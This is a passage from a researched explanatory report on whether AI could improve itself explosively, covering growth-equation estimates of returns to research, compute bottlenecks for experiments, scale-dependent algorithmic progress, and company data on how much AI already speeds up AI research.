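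Several models have partly replaced it. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also links computing power to automation but focuses on investment and the economy. Davidson and Houlden model what happens after AI takes over AI research in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*.

The AI Futures Project's model extends the trend in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, and no longer estimates the necessary computation from the human brain. It then estimates how quickly AI learns to choose good experiments. Some of its simulations go from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence in months, while in others progress slows until more chips arrive. Lifland gives a 30 per cent chance of getting from fully automated programming to superintelligence within a year, and a 60 per cent chance within three years.

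### Do language models count as evidence?

Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of their 2021 exchange looking for a prediction on which they disagreed. Christiano expected programming assistants to improve steadily, with their earnings perhaps doubling every year. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be very surprised if they stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two. Steady progress therefore supports Christiano's view but is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's, which allows almost anything before the jump. Christiano complained that someone who makes so few predictions shouldn't claim that events have proved him right.

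Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found one question they disagreed on, about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky thought it a little more likely than Christiano did, and AIs from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Because their estimates were fairly close, the result favours Yudkowsky only slightly. It also shows that AI can improve faster than a believer in steady progress expects, even if there is no break in the trend.

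Yudkowsky cites GPT-3 as evidence against Hanson, because one model could suddenly do many things that nobody had trained it for separately. But he also wrote that such models combine shallow patterns and lack the deeper generality that humans have, so their smooth progress is weak evidence about what will happen when an AI acquires that generality. Both claims can be true, but together they make his view hard to test. Davidson assumes in his model that present methods will lead all the way to human-level AI, while Byrnes thinks they won't.

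Events since 2021 mostly support Christiano on one important point. Companies released many models of intermediate ability between the early programming assistants and the agents that now do original mathematics, and people found most of them useful. This makes a large gap in ability less likely for AIs developed from today's language models, but it is much weaker evidence about a method that nobody has tried. Sable falls between these cases because it is a reasoning model much like existing ones until Galvanic connects 200,000 GPUs in a new way.

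## Could AI software improve itself explosively on a fixed stock of chips?

AI software could improve itself explosively on a fixed stock of chips, provided that AI takes over AI research completely and new ideas don't become too hard to find. Estimates from past AI research suggest that the gains would outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. But the data behind these estimates are poor, and with modest corrections they predict a slowdown instead of an explosion. Even on the favourable estimates, the process would take many months, rather than a single night as it does for Sable.

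### Better software means more researchers

The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who used it in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity across an economy. Applied to AI, it is

rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much work a company gets from each chip. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The two exponents stand for the two things that hold research back:

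- λ (lambda) reflects duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.6, they make only 52 per cent more, because some of them repeat each other's work or wait for each other.
- β (beta) reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If it is 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the team's percentage gain by 24 per cent.

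While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so L = C × A, where C is the computing power. Ord puts this into the first equation and gets

rate of improvement in A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ − β) on a fixed stock of chips. Growth therefore speeds up as the software improves if λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, each doubling of A adds enough AI researchers to raise the growth rate by 52 per cent, but new ideas also become harder to find, which cuts the resulting rate by 24 per cent. The net effect is a 15 per cent increase in the growth rate.

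In this version, the number of AI researchers grows but their ability stays the same. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also apply the equation to AIs that become more capable. To do so, they assume that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, which they admit is questionable.

Most writers compare λ with β using a single number, r, the returns to research effort, but they define it differently. Chan and colleagues define r as λ/β, while Ord defines it as 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates when r is above 1 on either definition, but the values otherwise differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, r is 1.5 by the first definition and 1.2 by the second. From here on, r means λ/β.

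### An example with two outcomes

Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.4 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. Each later doubling then takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If λ is instead 0.4 and β is 0.6, each later doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before.

| Doublings | Software efficiency | Time if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 | Time if λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
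| 1 | 2 times the start | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5 | 32 times | 23 months | 40 months |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 35 months | 10 years |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 43 months | 50 years |

In the accelerating case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that the formula reaches infinity after about 46 months. No real software can do that, so the formula must stop working before then. In the other case, the software never stops improving, but after ten doublings, the next one takes two years.

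The two columns look almost the same at first. The second doubling takes 5.2 months in one and 6.9 in the other, and a company that measured its progress roughly could easily mistake one for the other.

### What past research says about r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If efficiency quadruples while effort doubles, r is 2. In a 2025 study for Forethought, Eth and Davidson made this comparison for several areas of AI and computer science, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. They concluded that r was probably above 1, meaning that software was improving faster than research effort was growing.

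Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, repeated the exercise for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured effort by counting published papers. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, with very wide ranges around them. The 90 per cent interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above the threshold, but the intervals for the other two fields start below it, at 0.38 and 0.73.

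Counting papers is a crude method. For example, language models use "residual connections", an idea that drew heavily on computer vision research, but a count of language papers leaves that research out. If the number of researchers outside the count grew more slowly than the number inside it, as Ho and Whitfill think likely, the true r is higher than their estimate.

They tried a second method, based on OpenAI's growth after late 2022. Software efficiency rose about threefold a year, while the company's computing power rose 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold. If chips account for two thirds of the research effort and staff for the rest, r is about 0.96. Whether r is above or below the threshold of 1 therefore depends on what they count. Correcting for the chips that experiments need would push all of their estimates below 1.

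### A tenfold speed-up in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues published the best-known forecast from these figures in September 2026. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic. They forecast that if r stays at Ho and Whitfill's levels after full automation, and nothing else gets in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks.

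The calculation has four steps:

1. Averaged over the three fields, Ho and Whitfill's estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, a difference of 0.39.
2. Each doubling of software efficiency therefore makes progress about 31 per cent faster, and each takes 76 per cent as long as the last.
3. Progress becomes ten times as fast after 8.5 doublings, which the paper rounds up to nine.
4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does at the current pace, nine take about 17 months.

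The λ estimate of 1.40 is odd because duplicated effort should keep λ at or below 1. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call such estimates unrealistic. They say there is too little data to determine λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio is more reliable.

The ratio alone isn't enough to give the 1.5 years, though, because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.43, the ratio is still about 1.4, but a tenfold speed-up now takes 20 doublings and about three years. By then the software is a million times as efficient, and it may not have that much room to improve. Davidson and Houlden guess that software could improve by a factor of between a million and 10 quadrillion after full automation before reaching its limits.

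The length of the first doubling matters just as much. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, mention one simple measure of progress, by which better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is a doubling of efficiency about every nine months. Starting from nine months instead of 4.5 would double the time to a tenfold speed-up, to nearly three years. This measure probably misses some progress, because GPT-2 was small and many newer methods help mainly with larger models.

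However, the calculation also leaves out something that would speed progress up. It starts from today's rate, as if full automation brought no immediate boost. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's current chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million human researchers once AIs reach expert level, if those AIs need no more computing power than today's models. The company can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model uses around 500,000 on a task that takes a human researcher a day. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, but even the low end is far above the few thousand people who now work at such companies. Even with a lot of duplicated effort, that many researchers should speed up progress considerably at the start.

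### Doubts about the model

The estimates of r come from years when computing power grew very quickly, and some of the software progress in those years may have depended on that growth. Many methods help only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient and runs 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If the runs stop growing, gains of that kind stop too, so r on a fixed stock of chips would be lower than the historical figure.

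Davidson accepts this but expects the effect to be small, because he guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for their training runs to grow much. He asks companies to publish the data that would test this guess.

The estimates of r may also be too low. Most leave out improvements made after the main stage of training, such as better use of tools. They also treat a more capable AI as equal to a larger number of weaker ones, which may undervalue it.

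The equation may not hold when progress is very fast. Economists have tested it on growth of a few per cent a year, but an explosion would be many times faster. The equation also puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it predicts that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version that limits how much adding researchers can speed up progress, but Ho and Whitfill note that it is harder to fit to data.

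One of two further obstacles that Chan and colleagues consider is a shortage of data. The supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. AI research is less affected than biology, because an AI can test its changes quickly and learn from the results. An explosion that starts in AI research might therefore not spread to biology at the same speed.

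The second is any task that AI can't do. By Amdahl's law, research can go at most ten times as fast if people still have to do a tenth of it. In a 2026 paper, Davidson, Basil Halperin and others found that sufficiently fast automation could in principle overcome such bottlenecks, but they allowed for AI-designed hardware as well as software. Nobody has good evidence about which research tasks will take longest to automate.

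### The AI Futures Project's models

The AI Futures Project gets faster takeoffs by modelling AIs that improve in judgement as well as grow in number. An AI that chooses its experiments well makes faster progress on the same chips, even if the company runs no extra copies. Ord thinks the economists' model lacks this kind of improvement, but nobody has measured how quickly AIs' judgement will improve once they exceed the best human researchers.

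The forecast behind *AI 2027* doesn't estimate λ or β. At its top speed of 2,000 times normal, the 95 years of human work in the last stage would take about 17 days, less time than one of today's large training runs. So the superintelligence would have to come from something other than a new model trained in the usual way, or training would have to become much faster.

The group's newer model doesn't always end in a fast takeoff, and in some of its simulations progress stalls until more chips arrive.

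### How long does each round take?

In the growth equation, every improvement helps with research as soon as someone finds it. In practice, a company must first train a new model that includes the improvement. Ord shows that if each round of improvement takes a fixed time, ability can't go to infinity by any date, no matter how much each round adds. Only a finite number of rounds fit into the time before that date, and each adds a finite amount.

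The curve has a vertical asymptote, a date at which it rises without limit, only if the generation time falls towards zero fast enough. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a quarter and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. But if the rounds take a year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no asymptote. A hundred rounds take about five years, and a million take about 14. The size of the gain in each round matters surprisingly little, since even a small fixed gain produces an asymptote on the first schedule and no gain is large enough to produce one on the second.

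Suppose that the company in the earlier example can put its improvements to use only once every three months, when a training run ends. With the same values of λ and β, its software would be about 800 times as efficient after 45 months as at the start, compared with about 48 million times under the original formula. Progress still accelerates, because each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last, but the growth curve never becomes vertical. The same delay would stretch the 17 months that Chan and colleagues calculate to about 27.

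Three months is roughly the right length, since leading training runs can take that long or longer. Chan and colleagues mention two ways round the problem. A company can keep improving one model after its main training, which takes less time, or use more efficient methods to shorten the next run. Forethought also expects efficiency gains to make training and experiments faster and faster. But any gain a company uses to save time reduces the improvement in that round. If a new method halves the computation a model needs, the company can finish in half the time or train a better model in the same time.

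An AI can already complete some rounds of improvement in seconds by rewriting its scaffold, the software around a model that manages its tools and memory. Ord thinks such loops will quickly run out of improvements if the model itself stays the same. Sable's first night depends on such a loop, because Sable changes how it thinks while its weights stay fixed. The growth model therefore gives little support to that scene, even with a high r.

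Ord expects an explosion to pass through several phases. As AI takes over from people, each round of improvement gets shorter and growth accelerates. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles at a constant but much higher percentage rate. Finally, progress levels off as the software approaches its limits. This is less dramatic than an asymptote but could still be dangerous. Even if AI research sped up tenfold and never accelerated again, it would fit a decade of progress into each year.

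### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks the feedback from AI improving itself is much too weak to cause an explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates from current data that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology, and says he could be wrong, since forecasters have often underestimated AI.

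Naam's chart of the loop's strength links to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, so his estimate can be compared with the others. The model separates two effects of better software on research. The first is the direct effect of existing software, which makes further improvements harder or easier to find. In Jones's model, the strength of this effect is 1 − β. The second is that better software makes AI more capable, so the AI does more research. Progress accelerates without outside help if the two strengths add up to more than 1, so in Jones's model the second must exceed β.

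When AI does all the research, the strength of the second effect equals λ. In the example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the strength is 0.6 and needs to be above 0.4. While people still do much of the work, a better AI adds less, so the strength might be only 0.2, half of what the loop needs, even though λ and β haven't changed.

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, so the effect would need to be 1.7 times as strong to reach the threshold. If the same threshold applies, Naam's estimate would mean a gain of only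 1.5 to 3 per cent per point.

| Estimate | How much of the research AI does | Strength of the loop compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, from counts of papers | All of it | 1.2 to 1.9 times |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Part of it, as now | About 0.6 times |
| Naam | Part of it, as now | 0.1 to 0.2 times |

The first row differs from the other two mainly because it assumes that AI does more of the research. Ho and Whitfill ask what would happen if every gain in software became a gain in research labour, and they leave out the shortage of chips. The other two estimates start from AI that helps people who still do part of the work themselves. Naam disagrees with Cunningham and colleagues about how much a better model speeds up research, unless he also uses a higher threshold. The size of that speedup depends on how one reads the companies' own data, and Naam believes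 OpenAI's figures show a weak loop.

Chan and colleagues cite the same model as Naam but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They agree that the gains haven't reached the threshold but think newer systems are probably getting close to it. The 9 per cent figure fits their reading better than his, especially since Cunningham and colleagues find that the return has been rising. But the figure is a rough average, and in a note on the paper, METR (2026) describes the calibration as "very loose" and as a first draft.

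A weak feedback loop now is also poor evidence of how strong a fully automated one would be. While people still do the last tenth of the work, research can speed up at most tenfold, and better AI adds less and less as it nears that limit. If AI then learns to do the last tenth too, the limit disappears, and the loop could become several times stronger within one generation of models.

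## Would a shortage of chips for experiments stop the acceleration?

A shortage of chips would probably limit how much AI systems doing research could speed up AI progress, but nobody knows where the limit lies. If it is low, progress would become a few times faster and then fade, however many of these systems a company runs. If it is high, software could still become thousands of times as efficient in little more than a year. The first attempt to measure the limit from AI companies' choices gave two opposite answers.

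### A million researchers and the same chips

AI research is largely experimental. Someone thinks of a better way to train models, trains one that way and checks whether it improves. The growth equation in the last section leaves these experiments out. In that equation, better software adds researchers, but they would still need chips to test their ideas, and better software doesn't increase the supply of chips.

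Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers who test 1,000 ideas a month, and each test occupies 100 chips for that month. The company replaces them with a million equally good AI researchers but has no more chips for experiments. There are two extreme possibilities:

- Every idea needs its 100 chips, however long anyone thinks about it first. The AIs have a million ideas and test 1,000 of them, so progress is no faster than before.
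- Thought can fully replace experiments. If a month's work by ten researchers is worth as much as one test, the AIs do the equivalent of 100,000 extra tests, and progress is about 90 times as fast.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to describe where an industry lies between these extremes. σ is 0 in the first case and infinite in the second. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to chips, a company that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more chips per researcher.

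The usual formula for combining the two inputs is

research effort = [γK^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

where K is the computing power for experiments, L is labour and γ (gamma) is the weight on computing power. When σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling that no amount of labour can break through. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, extra labour speeds up research by these factors:

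| σ | 1,000 times the labour | 1 million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson reports that estimates from other parts of the economy imply a maximum speed-up in AI research of between 2 and 100 times. Sceptics often cite an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7 between labour and capital in American factories, which would allow AI research to go only five or six times as fast.

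Once research effort reaches its ceiling, progress starts to slow, because ideas keep getting harder to find and extra researchers can no longer make up for it. But software can still improve a lot before progress falls back to today's pace. Suppose σ is 0.83 and a company whose software had been doubling in efficiency every 4.5 months gets the whole 32-fold speed-up on the first day. If β is 0.4, each doubling cuts the pace by 24 per cent. The pace returns to today's after 12 or 13 doublings, a little over a year later, when the software is nearly 6,000 times as efficient. With σ at 0.7, the gain over a similar period is only about 57-fold. The first case would feel like an explosion to people outside the company, but neither case meets the formal definition of one, since progress slows after the first day.

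### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when software progress would explode on a fixed stock of chips. In the notation of the last section, their conditions are:

| σ | Condition for an explosion | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β | The same as r above 1, so chips don't change the condition |
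| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β | Only labour's share of the research effort can grow |
| Below 1 | β < 0 | Ideas would have to get easier to find |

If β were negative, a fixed team of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. The middle condition is also hard to meet. If chips account for two thirds of the research effort, r has to be above 3, but the central estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* run from 1.2 to 1.9.

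To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how computing power per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to staff. They did the calculation in two ways:

- In the first, only the total amount of computing power for research matters. This gives a σ of 2.58, so labour can easily replace computing power.
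- In the second, what matters is the number of near-frontier experiments, whose size is in proportion to the company's largest training runs. This gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two calculations lead to different interpretations of the same spending. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing power as it became much cheaper relative to staff. That pattern usually means a company is using the cheaper thing to replace something else. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of an experiment of proportional size rose faster than wages. Judged by that price, companies spent a larger share on computing power as it got more expensive, probably because they couldn't do without it.

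Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu lacked direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although the second calculation is meant to measure how companies respond when such experiments become more expensive. The true ratio may also be very different. Epoch AI found that final training runs used only a minority of research and development computing at three companies, including the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai. The error would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

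The first estimate also depends on the data, dropping to 1.49 with observations from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 with a different measure of chip prices. Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold. This matters less in practice than it seems, because with equal weights the ceiling at 0.89 would be around 300 times today's pace.

One technical result favors the second calculation. If total computing power were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change σ, but it cuts σ from 2.58 to about 0. This counts against the first calculation but doesn't show that the second is right. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies could measure σ directly by giving research teams random amounts of staff and computing power, though this would be expensive.

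### Do experiments have to grow with the largest models?

The answer depends on whether experiments must grow along with the largest models to stay informative. Suppose a company's research chips can run 100 tests a month, each a hundredth the size of its largest training run. If better methods make all training ten times as efficient, the company can run 1,000 tests a month on models as capable as the old test models. But its largest model will have improved too. If tests must still be a hundredth the size of the largest training run to be informative, the company can still run only 100 a month.

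Better software eases the shortage of experiments by itself if tests can stay the same size, but not if they have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software intelligence explosion is impossible in the second case, but they think it is unclear which case holds.

Small experiments can predict a lot about large models, as scaling laws show, but they have also misled the whole field. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI used fairly small models to work out how to divide a growing computing budget between a larger model and more training data, and they recommended too little data. Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind found that model and data should grow at the same rate, a rule called Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) calculate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the mistake wasted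 almost no computation at the scale of the original experiments, but by 2023 would have made a typical leading training run need 3.7 times as much.

### How much past progress depended on scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed known improvements from small models to measure how much each had helped. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements together gave only 7.9 because some overlapped.

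Most of the missing progress appears to come from the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which helps more as models grow. It replaced an older design, the LSTM, after 2017. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extending that trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from the change of design alone. Chinchilla scaling and a few smaller improvements bring the total gain to 3,360-fold.

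Two changes whose benefits depend on scale account for 88 per cent of that total, counted in doublings. For a very small training run, progress over the 11 years may have been only about 20-fold, or about 1.3 times a year, compared with 2.1 times a year for the largest runs.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar pattern. Josephson's team tested several improvements on a model with 165 million parameters, about a tenth the size of GPT-2. Together, the improvements that help at every size made training 3.5 times as efficient, compared with published estimates of 10 to 50 times for the Transformer at large scale. But the team relied partly on the literature to decide which improvements need scale. Neither study covers the training that turns a language model into a reasoning model.

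These results mean that some of the measured progress since 2017 came from using the Transformer in larger training runs rather than from new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping beyond a limit set by the size of the training runs. In that case, if training compute is 1,000 units, ability cannot exceed 1 million, however good the algorithms become.

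They also give a good reason why the future could be different. Companies expected to have more chips every year, so they looked for methods that would work well with more. An AI that had to improve itself on a fixed number of chips would look for methods that get the most out of them, as university researchers with small budgets already do to some extent.

The evidence also doesn't show that a company needs huge experiments to find improvements whose benefits grow with scale. The largest Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had only 29 million parameters, yet its advantage over the LSTM was already growing. A researcher who tests an idea at several small sizes can look for the same trend. If such trends are reliable, small experiments are more useful than the objection assumes. The 352-fold estimate is also in doubt if they aren't. The hardest ideas to find this way are those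 that do nothing, or even do harm, until models are large. Josephson's example is multi-query attention, a way to save memory that helped the small models of 2019 little but became important in later, larger ones.

### Ways round the shortage

Davidson answers the sceptics partly by pointing to the past ten years, when the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run fell, but algorithmic progress didn't slow. This is strong evidence that σ isn't 0, because if it were, fewer experiments would have meant less progress. It is weaker evidence that there is no ceiling, since companies were also hiring quickly and the extra researchers may have made up for the drop in experiments. Josephson adds that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100s, more than most researchers could have hoped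 to use a few years ago.

Better management of experiments would help, as the forecast behind *AI 2027* assumes, but a company can make most of the gains only once. If a quarter of the computing power goes to runs that fail because of bugs, preventing every bug would allow a third more useful experiments. If one test in ten finds something useful, choosing only those tests would make testing ten times as productive. Together, these changes would give about a 13-fold gain. After that, the company would need better ideas or tests that use less computing power.

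Forethought's essay argues that much smarter researchers would have better ideas, and that the economic estimates leave this out because they come from workplaces that added workers of ordinary ability. That is a fair criticism of using factories to predict AI research, but today's AI agents offer only modest support for the essay's optimism. In a METR test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. They found the first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run, while human researchers' returns declined much more slowly. A superhuman researcher might do much better, but the essay's argument depends on showing that it would.

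Davidson also points out that companies use their inputs more flexibly in the long run, because they have time to reorganise. An industry with a sudden surplus of labour eventually finds ways of working that need less capital, and fast AIs might reorganise research in days or weeks instead of years. They might also find a route to better AI that needs few experiments, and one such route would be enough. Both are possible, but testing a new way of doing research also requires chips.

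AIs that do research also need chips to think. In the most extreme example in the essay, AIs replace an experiment by doing all of a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. Davidson presents this only as proof that labour can replace computing power in principle. In practice, it would take far more computing power than running the experiment. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model, leaves a full account of how companies would divide chips among thinking, experiments and other uses to future research. Sable faces the same choice on its first night, when it has 200,000 GPUs and can't think with any that it uses to train a test model.

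Davidson expects σ to be between about 0.83 and 1, mainly because ceilings below about 30 seem too low to him, given everything a vast number of superhuman researchers could do. This is an educated guess about the speed-up that σ is supposed to predict. Although he is one of the best-known defenders of a software intelligence explosion, he puts the chance that software progress multiplies effective training compute by at least 100,000 within a year, without new hardware, at only 10 to 40 per cent.

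### Waiting for more chips

The supply of chips for experiments isn't completely fixed. A company could move chips from serving customers to research overnight. If about half of OpenAI's computing power served users, as in 2025, this would roughly double its research computing. A company could also use chips it had already ordered. The world's total AI computing capacity has recently doubled about every seven months.

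Chan and colleagues note that a company can use better software almost immediately, while better hardware usually depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. AI already helps design chips and might one day run the robots that make them, but factories still have to make each new design. Local opposition can also stop construction, and it ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

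An intelligence explosion that comes from software alone could be over in about a year. Given these delays, a data centre begun in its first month wouldn't be ready in time, so the explosion would have to happen almost entirely on chips that already existed or were on order. If experiments need a fixed share of the largest training run's computing power and thought can't replace them, software alone can't cause an explosion, and AI has to speed up the supply of chips as well.

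Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, treat software as the first of three loops through which AI could build better AI. Hardware can keep an acceleration going even when the software loop is too weak to do so alone. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, better AI earns more money, which buys more chips, and this loop's strength adds to the software loop's. With the software loop at about 0.6 of the threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration, money and chips would have to supply the other 0.4. Such an acceleration could still transform AI, but it would depend on factories and construction, and would probably take years.

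## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is probably speeding up AI research already, though by much less than you might expect from its share of the work. AI writes more than 90 per cent of the code at Anthropic, and outside evaluators estimate that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they were in 2024 and most of 2025. AI also writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but in October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up.

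These figures measure three different things, so they are easy to misread. Automation is the share of research tasks that AI does. Research speed is how quickly a company's staff and AIs together get results. The speed of capability gains is how quickly the company's models improve, which also depends on chips, data and how hard the next idea is to find. A company could automate most of its research without its models improving any faster.

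### How much of the work does AI do?

The companies' own figures on automation have risen quickly:

| Company | What it measured | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Code written by AI | A few per cent (January 2025) | Over 90% (September 2026) |
| Anthropic | Research and development work led by AI | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| OpenAI | Tasks of two to four hours that AI agents finish unaided | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
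| OpenAI | Tasks of four to eight hours that AI agents finish unaided | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes that need no human steering or contribution | No figure | About 12% (October 2026) |

Anthropic's latest code figure comes from a securities filing, which Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The 26 per cent figure comes from Anthropic's own models, which rated how much of the work Claude had led. Chan and colleagues note that people still supervised that work at a high level. If the models overrate Claude's contribution, the 26 per cent is too high.

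OpenAI's figures come from its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, and the hours are estimates of how long a person would need. Success varies widely by type of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

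In *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If many of those were failures, the true success rate was lower. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

In the same report, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with the October figures, because an AI that can sometimes do several days' work may still fail at most half-day tasks without help. People still choose what to research, and agents produced very little text on high-level planning.

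Companies use far more AI in research than they did at the start of the year. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures usage by what it would cost at public prices. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users consume as much as $23,000 of AI a day. But these figures measure what goes into research, and doubling the spending doesn't necessarily double the discoveries.

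### Why AI can write most of the code without making research much faster

Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week writing code and the other half choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If AI writes all the code and makes coding ten times as fast, the coding takes two hours instead of 20. The other work still takes 20 hours, so the researcher finishes the week's work in 22 hours and is 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the researcher would be only twice as fast.

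The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's 26 per cent. If AI did that share of the work instantly and helped with nothing else, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if AI mostly leads work that people wouldn't otherwise have done.

Researchers also change what they do when code becomes cheap. For example, they might test five versions of an idea instead of thinking carefully about which one to test. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to allow for this. He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that new code is as valuable as old code and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest version of his model,

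researcher speed-up = (increase in code output)^(share of time once spent coding)

which gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The answer hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work, because the eightfold increase already reflects how much extra code researchers chose to write.

The assumption about the value of new code is the weakest. AI often uses more lines than a person would for the same job, 1.83 times as many by Kwa's rough estimate from an earlier METR trial. With that correction, and if AI helps less with code where mistakes are serious, the speed-up falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. People also ask AI for things they would never have written by hand. Kwa has seen colleagues redo a project's entire statistical method for one quick check. He settles on a speed-up of about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

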